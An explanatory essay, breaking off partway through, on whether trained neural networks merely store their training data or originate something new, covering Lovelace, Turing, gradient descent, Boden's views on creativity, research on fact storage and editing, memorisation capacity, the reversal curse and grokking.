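# Do trained neural networks only store knowledge, or does training create something new?

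## What is the dispute, and how is a network trained?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its makers set the weights through a procedure called training rather than choosing them by hand. Training starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them repeatedly until the network's outputs are close to the right answers on a large set of examples. After training, the weights usually stay fixed while the network is in use. Language models, which write text, and image generators are neural networks, and the largest have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

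People disagree about what a trained neural network is. Some see it as a store that can return or rearrange what its training examples contained but cannot add to it. Others think training creates something new, which no person designed and no example contains. The argument is older than both neural networks and electronic computers.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She opened Note G by warning against exaggerated ideas of the machine. The Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she wrote, but it can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In her view, it could follow a mathematical analysis but could not anticipate one.

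Lovelace accepted that the Engine could produce results nobody already knew. At the end of Note F, just before her famous remark, she pointed out that it could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, as long as the operator knew the series of operations. She even imagined inventing an arbitrary law for a series and having the Engine compute numbers that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she expected little practical use from this. On her account, these results originated with the person who knew what to order, not with the Engine.

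Later writers made Lovelace's remark more restrictive. Franceschelli (2021), in *Creativity and Machine Learning*, quotes her as writing that the Engine "can only do" what we order. Bringsjord and Ferrucci, in *Setting the Stage*, similarly paraphrase her as arguing that computers create nothing, because creating requires originating and computers, which merely do what programs order, originate nothing. Lovelace's own sentence doesn't contain "only", which matters because a machine that learns is the obvious candidate for doing more than its makers know how to order.

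A century later the mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave two replies that people still use. The first addressed a variant of the objection, that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who can be certain that their own original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching. The second addressed a version he thought better, that a machine can never "take us by surprise". Machines surprised him all the time, he wrote, largely because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He expected critics to answer that the surprise was his own mental act and no credit to the machine, and he did not try to change their minds. But he thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that a mind that knows a fact knows all its consequences at once, and so they see no merit in merely working them out.

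His other reply was that a machine could learn. Instead of writing a program to imitate an adult mind, one could write a simpler program to imitate a child's and then educate it, partly through rewards and punishments. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Turing thought this made it strange to claim that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do, and he noted in a footnote that the word "only" was not Lovelace's. He also recommended including a random element in the machine. He saw learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and many different behaviours would probably do so. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can try 51, then 52 and so on, or draw numbers at random until one works (81 does). Random drawing requires no record of past attempts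 and avoids searching through a long run of numbers that contains no solutions.

Turing saw a puzzle in the idea of a machine that learns. If its rules completely describe how it will react, whatever happens to it, how can learning change those rules? He answered that learning changes only lesser rules that hold temporarily, while the rules governing the changes stay the same. Modern training closely fits this description, because the training procedure stays the same throughout while the weights change.

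Turing's reply that machines surprise him is weaker than his reply that they can learn. One philosophical objection is that Lovelace wrote about originating and never mentioned surprise, and that neither implies the other. An eclipse can surprise someone who has not checked an almanac, but it originates nothing. A mathematician can prove an original theorem that all her colleagues expected her to prove. By Turing's own account, machines surprised him mostly because he had not worked out what they would do. In a BBC broadcast the following year, he still linked surprise to originality, and was inclined to credit a machine with originating something if it did something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated.

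The same objection also makes a more ambitious claim. It holds that originating something requires understanding what other people expect well enough to depart from it in a way they can still follow, and that a machine that learns a task gains only the ability to do it unaided. This standard is so high that it would rule out a neural network almost regardless of what the network produced. The objection's more modest claim doesn't depend on this theory, and it is hard to see how Turing could have argued against it.

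### The two claims

Some people still hold versions of Lovelace's position. In a Mind Matters conversation (2020), the engineer Robert J. Marks said that computers, including deep learning systems, do what people train them to do, and that surprising results do not amount to creativity. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord agreed. Knappe (2024) argues in *Götterfunke* that a machine learning system draws statistical assumptions from a dataset, that the dataset therefore constrains it, and that this is the reason for the nickname "stochastic parrots". The strongest form of this storage claim is as follows.

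1. People wrote the training procedure and people supplied the examples. The final weights follow from these, together with some random numbers that carry no knowledge.
2. After training the weights stay fixed, and the weights and the input together determine what the network computes.
3. Whatever only passes on or rearranges what others supplied is not the source of it.
4. So a trained network originates nothing. Anything new in an output comes from those who made the examples, those who built the network or the person who typed the request.

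Support for the opposite view tends to begin with how little anyone understands of the finished product. Wyse (2019), in *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks*, writes that the design of a network, its learning rule and its exposure to data let it configure itself, while people lack the analytical tools to explain the resulting behaviour in human terms. There is a similar contrast in *Creativity in Machine Learning* (2016), between a training algorithm that is well understood and an effect on the system that is difficult to estimate. Neither passage goes on to conclude that anything originated in training. That conclusion needs a longer argument, the training claim:

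1. Nobody writes the final weights, and no example contains them.
2. Chance helps to select them. A second training run, on the same examples but with other random choices, ends with other weights.
3. The finished network gives correct answers on cases that were not among its examples, by methods that nobody specified.
4. Nobody can explain in full how the weights produce those answers.
5. A working method that was neither in the examples nor in the mind of any designer must have come into being during training.
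6. So training creates something new, and does so before anyone uses the network.

The two claims conflict less than their supporters tend to think, because the storage claim is mostly about the network in use and the training claim is mostly about how the network came to be. A person can accept both that a finished network adds nothing of its own and that training put something into it that no one supplied. The two sides disagree about whether the final weights count as "what others supplied" merely because they follow from a procedure and examples that others supplied. Anyone who says they do is treating the consequences of a fact as already present in the fact, an assumption Turing called a fallacy.

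An observer's inability to predict or explain a trained network's output does not show that training created something new. Turing put a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to work out from the replies how it would respond to an untried number. The program baffled observers, although Turing had written it himself. However, a machine passes the Lovelace Test, which *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014) summarises, if its designer cannot explain an output.

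### How training sets the weights

Both arguments depend on what happens when a network is trained. A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function (a common one turns negative sums into zero). The results go to the next layer, and the last layer gives the output.

A training program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For a language model, each example is a passage of text, and the right answer is the word that comes next (strictly a token, which may be a word or a fragment of one). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that word. It is about 0.69 if the probability was one in two, and about 2.3 if it was one in ten.

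The program then works out the gradient, a list with one slope for every weight. The slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises while the others stay still. Where the slope is positive, a slightly lower weight means a slightly lower loss, and where it is negative, a slightly higher weight does. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, turns this into a rule:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss on a batch

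A batch is a small group of examples chosen at random, which is why the method is called "stochastic". The step size is a small number that the engineers set. Engineers usually train large networks with refinements of the rule that also use gradients from earlier steps, but the logic is the same.

Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its output is w times its input. It is trained on two examples, input 1 with the right answer 3 and input 2 with the right answer 5. The loss is the square of the difference between output and answer, so the gradient is 2 × input × (output − answer). Training starts at w = 1, with a step size of 0.1 and batches of one example.

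Suppose the example with input 1 comes first. The output is 1, the loss is (1 − 3)² = 4 and the gradient is 2 × 1 × (1 − 3) = −4. The new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4. The example with input 2 comes next. The output is 2.8, the gradient is 2 × 2 × (2.8 − 5) = −8.8, and the weight rises to 1.4 + 0.88 = 2.28. If the two examples had come in the opposite order, the weight would have gone from 1 to 2.2 and then to 2.36.

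No single weight fits both examples, since one requires 3 and the other 2.5. The total loss is lowest at w = 2.6, and further passes with ever smaller steps bring the weight there whichever example comes first. Neither example contains 2.6 or the answer 10.4 that the network then gives for input 4. A supporter of the storage claim can fairly say that 2.6 is only a compromise that the data and the rule had fixed in advance. The toy case is too simple to show more, but with billions of weights the compromise may amount to a method for solving a problem. Many different settings of those weights may also fit the examples about equally well, in which case something other than the examples must determine which one training reaches.

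Chance enters a training run in four places:

- The starting weights. The program draws them at random, usually as small numbers near zero.
- The order of the examples. In the toy case it made a difference of 0.08 after two steps.
- Dropout, an optional technique in which the program switches off a random share of the units at each step, so that the network cannot come to depend on any one of them.
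- Hardware arithmetic. Computers round their results, so the order of an addition can affect the total. A machine that keeps three digits gets 100 from 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 if it adds from left to right, and 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. The processors used for training add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run.

The "random" numbers that determine the starting weights, the order of examples and dropout come from an ordinary calculation that begins from a chosen number, the seed. The same seed gives the same choices every time, but it does not control rounding differences on parallel hardware. Experiments are needed to find out how much any of this affects what the trained network can do.

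### From fixed weights to an output

Inference means running a trained network on an input without changing its weights. The network is then a fixed function, so the same input gives the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences. When a chatbot gives two different answers to the same question, the difference comes from a separate step after the network produces these numbers.

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, and a short piece of ordinary code then picks one. The code can always take the most probable word, in which case the same request leads to the same text, or it can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities. Turing described this kind of random choice in 1950, for a digital computer that has to imitate a less exact machine. When asked for the value of π, the computer chooses among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities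 of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. To choose, it can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and see where it falls when the probabilities are laid end to end. A draw of 0.62 gives 3.14, and a draw of 0.80 gives 3.15.

Random sampling chooses among words whose probabilities the weights have already set, so it adds no knowledge. KDnuggets' *Are Deep Neural Networks Creative?* (2016) distinguishes models that sample in this way from deterministic image-making processes. It argues that sampling is not enough for creativity, because the artists everyone calls creative produce coherent work. This partly supports the claim that networks only store knowledge. But the code adds each chosen word to the input before the network computes the next set of probabilities, so each choice affects the ones that follow. With ten plausible words at every step, there are 10²⁰ possible twenty-word sentences, and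 no collection of training text contains more than a tiny fraction of them.

### Three questions in one

Does such a sentence count as something new? Three separate questions hide in that one, and people on both sides slide between them.

1. Is the output new to the data, that is, absent from everything the network was trained on?
2. Is it new to the world, in that nobody is known to have produced it before?
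3. Did the machine originate it, or was the machine passing on or rearranging what others supplied?

Someone with access to the training data can check whether an output is new to the data by searching, at least for exact copies. Checking whether it is new to the world requires searching everything people have made, so the answer is never better than "as far as anyone knows". Searching can't settle whether the network originated the output, because that depends on what it takes to be the source of a thing. An output can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. A random string of forty letters is new to the data and almost certainly new to the world, but nobody would give a machine credit for it. A network that worked out Pythagoras's theorem from data that lacked it would have produced something new to the data but very old in the world. Lovelace's arbitrary series would give numbers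 new to everyone, but she still put their origin in the person who set the Engine to work.

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the philosopher Margaret Boden (2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable, and distinguishes two kinds of novelty. A P-creative idea (P for psychological) is new to the person who has it, even if others had it before. An H-creative idea (H for historical) is P-creative and has never occurred before in history. For a neural network, the training data take the place of a person's past, so "new to the data" corresponds roughly to P-creative and "new to the world" to H-creative.

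The correspondence is rough because a network also receives a user's request. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The remark is her own and imaginative, even though Shakespeare made it first. But if an adult had mentioned one or more of the key ideas while discussing the subject with her, one might withhold the credit. Judging any impressive output from a language model likewise requires checking what the user typed as well as what the training data contained.

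Other writers have tried to judge a product separately from its maker. Moody (2025), in *Beyond Stochastic Parrots*, calls a product creative if it is novel, valuable and surprising, and a producer creative if it makes such products with flair. Literary Hub's *Can Computers Create?* requires that the process add something original to an output beyond the training data and that human observers find the result valuable, whether or not anyone understands how it arose. Natale and Henrickson (2024), in *The Lovelace Effect*, instead study when users perceive a machine as creative, and show that the setting in which people encounter its work can encourage that perception. Their finding is a reason to give audience reactions little weight as evidence of whether a machine originated something.

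Boden also distinguished three ways new ideas arise. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style of thinking, which she calls a conceptual space, and finds ideas that its rules allow but nobody had reached. Most professional artists and scientists do this most of the time. Transformational creativity changes or drops one of the rules, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. Her example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring structure for benzene. Kekulé allowed the strings to close, and this opened up a whole branch of chemistry.

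Boden admitted that the line between exploring and transforming is not sharp, since even a trivial change of rule permits something that was impossible before. She thought combination was the hardest of the three for a computer. Producing combinations is easy, but keeping only the apt ones takes a vast store of knowledge about the world, which no program had in 2009. Language models trained on a large part of the written web have since changed that a good deal, so someone who objects that a network "only recombines" now concedes more than they would have when Boden wrote.

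Transformation bears most directly on the training claim. Boden's examples include evolutionary programs, in which fixed rules change other rules. SGD has the same structure, since it is a fixed procedure that changes the weights. One could say that a network in use explores a space defined by its weights, and that training builds that space. But this structure alone does not show whether training builds anything comparable to Kekulé's ring.

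Boden rejected the complaint that computers do only what the program tells them. She agreed that a computer can do only what its program *enables* it to do, but replied that if programmers could tell it explicitly what to do, there would be no bugs. She pointed to AARON, a drawing program that the artist Harold Cohen had developed since the late 1960s. Cohen said that he was a first-class colorist but that AARON was a world-class one, and he admitted that the program came up with color schemes he would not have had the courage to use. Those schemes were presumably H-creative in Boden's terms. She regarded the question of whether the creativity was "really" AARON's or Cohen's as a philosophical one with no clear answer.

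## In what sense does a trained network store knowledge?

There is good evidence that trained networks store facts. A language model without access to the internet or any documents can still complete "Dante was born in" with "Florence". Neither the prompt nor the code that runs the network contains the answer, so it must come from the weights. The disagreement is about what form the stored facts take.

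### Facts in the weights

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a language model could stand in for a database. The best model tested was BERT-large, a Google network with 340 million weights, trained to fill in hidden words using English Wikipedia and a collection of books. For each type of fact, the researchers wrote a sentence with a gap in it and had the model rank about 21,000 candidate words. On 41 types of fact from Wikidata, a public database, BERT-large ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time. It did so 74.5% of the time for one-to-one facts, such as national capitals, and 1.4% of the time on a separate set of birth dates.

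A conventional program for extracting facts from text scored 33.8% on the same Wikidata facts, but the researchers had given it sentences that stated the facts and had helped it match names. BERT-large scored 32.3% without such help, which was impressive for its time. But a program that always gave the same answer for each type of fact could have scored 22%, so a good part of BERT-large's score may have needed no knowledge of the particular subject. Petroni and colleagues also warned that the model might only have learned which words tend to occur together. Its accuracy rose with the number of times the answer appeared in the training text, but not with mentions of the subject. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, which is Florence, the model rated Rome and Florence about equally, followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. Unlike a database, which would have held either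 Florence or nothing, the model produced a ranking of plausible Italian cities.

Where in the network do such associations sit? Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one word's position to another's, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. The feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that their formula is almost the same as that of a memory. Leaving out constant terms, it is

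FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is a list of numbers that represents the text so far, K and V are tables of weights, and f is a function that turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of K is a key, and the matching row of V is its value. Multiplying x by a key gives a number that is large when the text fits the pattern the key responds to. The layer multiplies each value by its key's number, after f is applied, and adds up the results. If the first key gives 2, the second gives 0.5 and all the others are negative, the output is twice the first value plus half the second.

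Geva and colleagues checked this reading on a 16-layer model of Wikipedia text with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. They picked 160 keys at random, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial (one key responded to text ending in "substitutes"), while many in the upper layers concerned meaning, such as text about television shows. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the word that followed its key's strongest example up to 3.5% of the time. That is thousands of times better than chance, but a true lookup table would match 100% of the time.

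The same experiments show that the network is far from looking up one entry at a time. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 memories at once. In at least about 68% of the examples, the word ranked highest by the whole layer was not ranked highest by any single memory in it. The exceptions often involved very common words, such as "the", or very short inputs. So the network does store separate items, but its usual answer is a combination that no single item contains. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the formula and offers knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of it.

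### Rewriting a single fact

If a fact is stored at a particular place in the weights, it should be possible to find that place and change the fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to do both in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find the place, they ran a network three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it normally completes with "Seattle".

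1. In the first run they recorded all the numbers inside the network.
2. In the second they added random noise to the numbers that represented "Space Needle", so that "Seattle" usually became less probable.
3. In the third they added the same noise but restored the original numbers at one point in the network, and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

They repeated this for 1,000 facts and many locations in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single location, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the contribution of a feed-forward layer near that location recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention layer.

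To change a fact, they treated one table of feed-forward weights, W, as a memory that returns a value v when multiplied by a key k. They computed a key k\* for the subject by averaging over several texts that ended with its name. They then searched for a value v\* that would make the network answer "Paris" instead of "Seattle". The new weights are

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

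The term v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the desired value and the one the table now returns for the key k\*. C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and dividing by it in this way disturbs other memories as little as possible. After the change, the table returns exactly v\* for k\*.

In tests on 7,500 false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in virtually every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the researchers rephrased the question. For similar subjects whose old answer was still correct, the model gave that answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the storage claim, because a small, calculated change to one table altered one fact across many wordings and left most similar facts unchanged.

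When Meng and colleagues edited a network to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, other claims about him changed too, which would not happen in a database with one altered entry. The original model had completed a sentence about his collaborators with Marie Curie and radiation research. In the edited model's completion, Curie worked with a fellow physician, Joseph Lister, and invented the first vaccine. Nobody had entered either claim, and both are false. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that even a successfully edited model will produce plausible new claims with no basis in evidence. They also found that edits work in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

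A successful edit at some layer shows that a fact can be written there, but the network may have stored the original elsewhere or spread it over several layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports "surprising differences" between where tracing locates a fact and how editing behaves. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes how edits damaged the internal representations of toy networks that had learned artificial facts. Facts in a network seem to share too much of their machinery to be replaced one at a time, as rows in a table can be.

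### How much a network can hold

The size of the store matters as much as its form, because a store much smaller than the training data can't contain all of it. Researchers measure the size in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and a choice among 1,024 equally likely options takes ten bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and randomly assigned each a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer. No rule could predict these details, so the network had to store them. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so recording one takes about 16 bits, and recording all five details takes about 47 bits per person. Each person appeared about 1,000 times in the training text, with the details in varying order and each written in one of 50 sentence patterns,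 so the network almost never saw the same biography twice. Allen-Zhu and Li then calculated the smallest number of bits a network would need to be as accurate as theirs were. They found about 2 bits per weight across networks of many sizes and shapes, so one invented person's details take up the equivalent of about 23 weights.

How much a network retained depended heavily on repetition. When facts appeared only 100 times in training, storage fell to 1 bit per weight. When seven-eighths of the training text was filler, storage of those facts fell by a further factor of 20. Allen-Zhu and Li say that none of this is "word-by-word memorization". The model could use a stored fact to answer a question such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?", and further training could teach it to compare two people's birthdays.

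Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used data with even less structure. They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token contains 11 bits of information and each sequence 704. They measured memorisation by how much the trained network helps to compress a sequence. A standard compression scheme uses −log₂ p bits to encode a token to which the network gives probability p. If the network gave every correct token a probability of one half, the sequence would take 64 bits to encode, and the network would have stored the other 640.

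As the number of training sequences grew, the total amount a network memorised rose and then levelled off. The limit was between 3.5 and 3.6 bits per weight for networks with 100,000 to 20 million weights. A network with 6.9 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 complete sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision did not add storage.

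The two figures differ partly because the tasks differ, and no single constant seems to hold for all of them. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the measurement on random labels and got about 0.8 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 2 to 4 bits per weight as the likely range for language models. It also cites an estimate that a network would need about 1 trillion weights to memorise every fact in Wikidata.

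Even the highest of these figures leaves very little room for each piece of training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights whose makers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight it can hold

8,000,000,000 × 3.6 = 28,800,000,000 bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.

Spread evenly over the training text, the network's capacity is about 0.002 bits per token. A thousand-token article would get about 2 bits, enough to record the answers to two yes-or-no questions. The training text occupies about 7 terabytes on disk, roughly 1,900 times the network's capacity, so most of it can't be in the weights word for word. This calculation assumes that a figure measured on much smaller networks also holds for large ones, but the figure would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to change the conclusion.

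A network need not spread its capacity evenly across its training text. Suppose that storing a passage exactly took one bit per token beyond what general knowledge of the language already predicts. The same model could then hold nearly 29 billion tokens, about 0.2% of its training text, if it stored nothing else. That is much more text than English Wikipedia, which has about 4.5 billion words by Allen-Zhu and Li's count. The calculation therefore can't show that a network has not memorised a particular book.

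### Text that comes back word for word

Trained networks can reproduce some of their training text. *On Recipe Memorization and Creativity in Large Language Models* (Kvapil and Fajčík, 2025) cites 2023 work by Nasr and colleagues that extracted training data from language models. How much a model reproduces depends on the size of its training set. Morris and colleagues trained networks on web text with all duplicates removed. When the training sets were very small, the networks could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the sets grew, the share of passages they could complete fell until it was almost exactly the same as for passages they had never seen.

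Some passages are easy to predict, so a correct completion doesn't prove that the network stored the passage. For example, Morris and colleagues note that a model can output the right total for a sum it hasn't seen. A network can also retain traces of a passage it can't recite. In some of their tests, they could tell which passages had been in the training set with a score of 0.97, where guessing scores 0.5, although the network could complete none of them.

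Real training sets are messier than these because they contain many copies of popular texts. Repetition strongly affected storage in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, so one would expect networks to retain famous passages, standard licences and similar texts word for word far more often than an average web page.

Kvapil and Fajčík looked for something looser than exact copying. They had Mistral's Mixtral model write 20 recipes, and annotators compared each one with 18 recipes from the web. Only 8 of the 247 ingredients had no exact match, and a further search found each of those 8 in another recipe for the same dish. They conjecture that the model uses only ingredients it has seen. Of the steps, 29 (about 8%) had no exact match, but 12 of those came from a single recipe in which the model made the pasta from scratch while the web recipes used ready-made pasta. They had not yet run a further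 search for the steps.

This study was small, covered one model, and relied on web searches because Mixtral's training data was unavailable. The result for ingredients is also what one would expect from almost any competent cook, since white pepper in a Thai curry is unlikely to be new. The result supports the view that networks reuse familiar parts, but it provides little evidence about whether the combination was new to the data.

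Morris and colleagues also found that performance on unseen text got worse as the information in the training set approached the limit of what the network could store. Once the training set exceeded that limit, memorisation of individual passages declined and performance on unseen text rapidly improved. They suggest that a network without room to store passages separately has to share information between them, and that this sharing leads to generalisation. If so, limited storage is part of the reason networks learn anything more general than their examples.

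### Answers as weighted comparisons

A supporter of the storage claim can reply that a network may store its examples without storing them word for word. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos made the most ambitious argument of this kind. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, compares neural networks with an older method that keeps its training examples and answers a new query by comparing it with them. Such a kernel machine computes

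y = g(Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b)

Here x is the query, the xᵢ are the training examples, and K is the kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are. The numbers aᵢ and b come from training, and g is an optional simple function. In the sum, each example influences the answer in proportion to its similarity to the query.

The one-weight network from the earlier worked example shows how this could apply to gradient descent. Training on two examples raised its weight from 1 by 0.4 and then by 0.88, so for input 4 it gives 4 × 2.28 = 9.12. Of that, 4 comes from the starting weight, 1.6 from the first example and 3.52 from the second. The network no longer has the examples, but its answer still includes a contribution from each. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that one can rewrite any linear layer trained by gradient descent as a function of its training examples in this way.

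Networks with many layers are harder, because the effect of changing one weight depends on all the others and so varies during training. Domingos deals with this by adding up similarity over the whole of training, in what he calls the path kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(x′) dt

The symbol ∇y(x) stands for a gradient like the one used in training, but of the output for x instead of the loss. The dot product of two such gradients is large when the same changes to the weights would push both outputs in the same direction. The integral adds up these products along the path that the weights took during training. Domingos proves that, as the step size shrinks towards zero, the trained network's output becomes

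y = Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b

where b is the output of the network before training. He concludes that the weights are in effect a superposition of the training examples. In his view, this casts doubt on the common belief that deep networks discover new ways of representing their data.

The proof extends to SGD, where the random choice of batches decides when each example contributes. Domingos thought that something similar probably holds for refinements of gradient descent, but he did not prove it, and he left open what happens when the steps are not small. The formula itself has a more serious problem than these gaps.

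In an ordinary kernel machine, aᵢ is a fixed number for each example, so a table of the examples and their numbers is enough to answer any query. In Domingos's version, aᵢ and b both depend on the query, as he points out in his first remark after the proof. The value of b changes with the query because the untrained network gives different outputs for different inputs. The value of aᵢ changes because it is an average, over training, of how strongly the loss on example i depended on the network's output, and the average gives more weight to the moments when that example most resembled the query. Computing aᵢ for a new query would require the slopes for that query at every moment of training, so a table of examples and fixed numbers cannot replace the network.

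Domingos shows that moving the loss into the kernel makes every aᵢ equal to −1. But the "similarity" between a query and an example is then strange, because it partly depends on how wrong the network was about the example at each stage of training.

The theorem is also too general to settle the dispute. It covers any differentiable model trained in sufficiently small steps, so it applies both to a network that has stored a list of sums and to one that has learned a working method of addition. It does establish that the examples, the starting weights and the network's design together account for the output, which is close to the first premise of the storage claim. But concluding that the examples already contained the output requires a further assumption, which Turing rejected, that a fact contains its consequences.

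### Facts that work in one direction

Trained networks illustrate Turing's point. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) further trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Given the description, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time, but given the name, it produced the right description only 0.1% of the time. When the facts were taught with the name first, it was right 50% of the time in the order taught and never in reverse. In that reverse test, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the same set.

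Each fact came in 30 wordings, and the training data included other facts in both orders so that the model could learn that facts are reversible. Neither measure helped, nor did a much larger set of facts or a different model. Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it named the child only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him as her son. This second test is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

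A database that links Tom Cruise to his mother can be searched from either name, but a key-value memory returns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" only when given "Tom Cruise". A network's failure to recall the fact in reverse therefore fits what Geva and colleagues found in the feed-forward layers and the one-way edits of Meng and colleagues. This failure is evidence against the database comparison, but it also gives little support to the claim that training creates something new, because a network that had worked out what its facts imply would probably have learned the reverse link.

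The reversal curse is avoidable. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) traces much of it to what the network has to predict during training. On one test of reversal, GLM, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text, got about 80% right, while Llama, a Meta model trained to predict the next word, got none right. Changing the method used for Llama's additional training raised its score by about 70 points.

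*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that the reversal curse still appeared in models trained on trillions of tokens. It attributed this to the rarity of most facts, many of which are stated in only one order even across the whole internet. Training on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact, greatly improved performance on reversed questions. These results don't show how often the newest models still fail in this way.

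Berglund and colleagues found that the reversal curse disappears when "A is B" is in the prompt. GPT-4 can then easily conclude that B is A, even if the user has just made up the fact and neither it nor its reversal is in the weights. The weights must therefore contain some way of reversing a statement that works on names the network wasn't trained on, which a list of stored facts, however long, would not supply.

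## Can training produce a method that no example states?

GPT-4 is too large and too secret for outsiders to find out how it reverses a statement, but researchers have had more success working out the methods of tiny networks trained on sums. They often use modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which counting starts again after a fixed number, the modulus. Six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12).

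All the sums for a given modulus fit in one table. With modulus 113, the table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Researchers train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. The training data contain only sums, so anyone can check that no example states a method. The same check wouldn't work for a language model trained on the web, which contains many trigonometry lessons.

### Success long after memorisation

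In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 weights to fill in tables of this kind. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol. They did not tell the network that 8 comes after 7, or even that the symbols stood for numbers, so it could learn about the symbols only from the equations they appeared in. Power and colleagues compare the task to solving a Sudoku.

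One network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. It got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but had very little success on unseen examples until about step 100,000. Its accuracy on those then rose, coming close to perfect only after nearly a million steps. Power and colleagues called this delayed success grokking. If the run had stopped at step 10,000, the network would have seemed only to have memorized its examples.

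The delay depends on the amount of data. When networks trained on 25 to 30% of a table of ways to combine rearrangements of five objects, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the typical delay by 40 to 50%. On some tables, networks found no pattern in the time allowed. With the rule x³ + xy² + y (mod 97), they memorised their training equations but did not find the pattern even when trained on 95% of the table. A perfect score on the training examples is therefore not enough to tell whether a network has learned a general method.

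### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a single-layer transformer contains once it has grokked. They trained it on 30% of the addition table for modulus 113, about 3,830 sums, and tested it on the other 8,900 or so. A typical input was "57 98 =", for which the right answer is 42. Each training step used all the training sums.

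The network adds numbers in the way that a clock face does. On a twelve-hour clock the method has three steps:

1. Turn each number into an angle. A full circle is 360 degrees, so each hour takes up 30. The number 8 becomes 240 degrees and 6 becomes 180.
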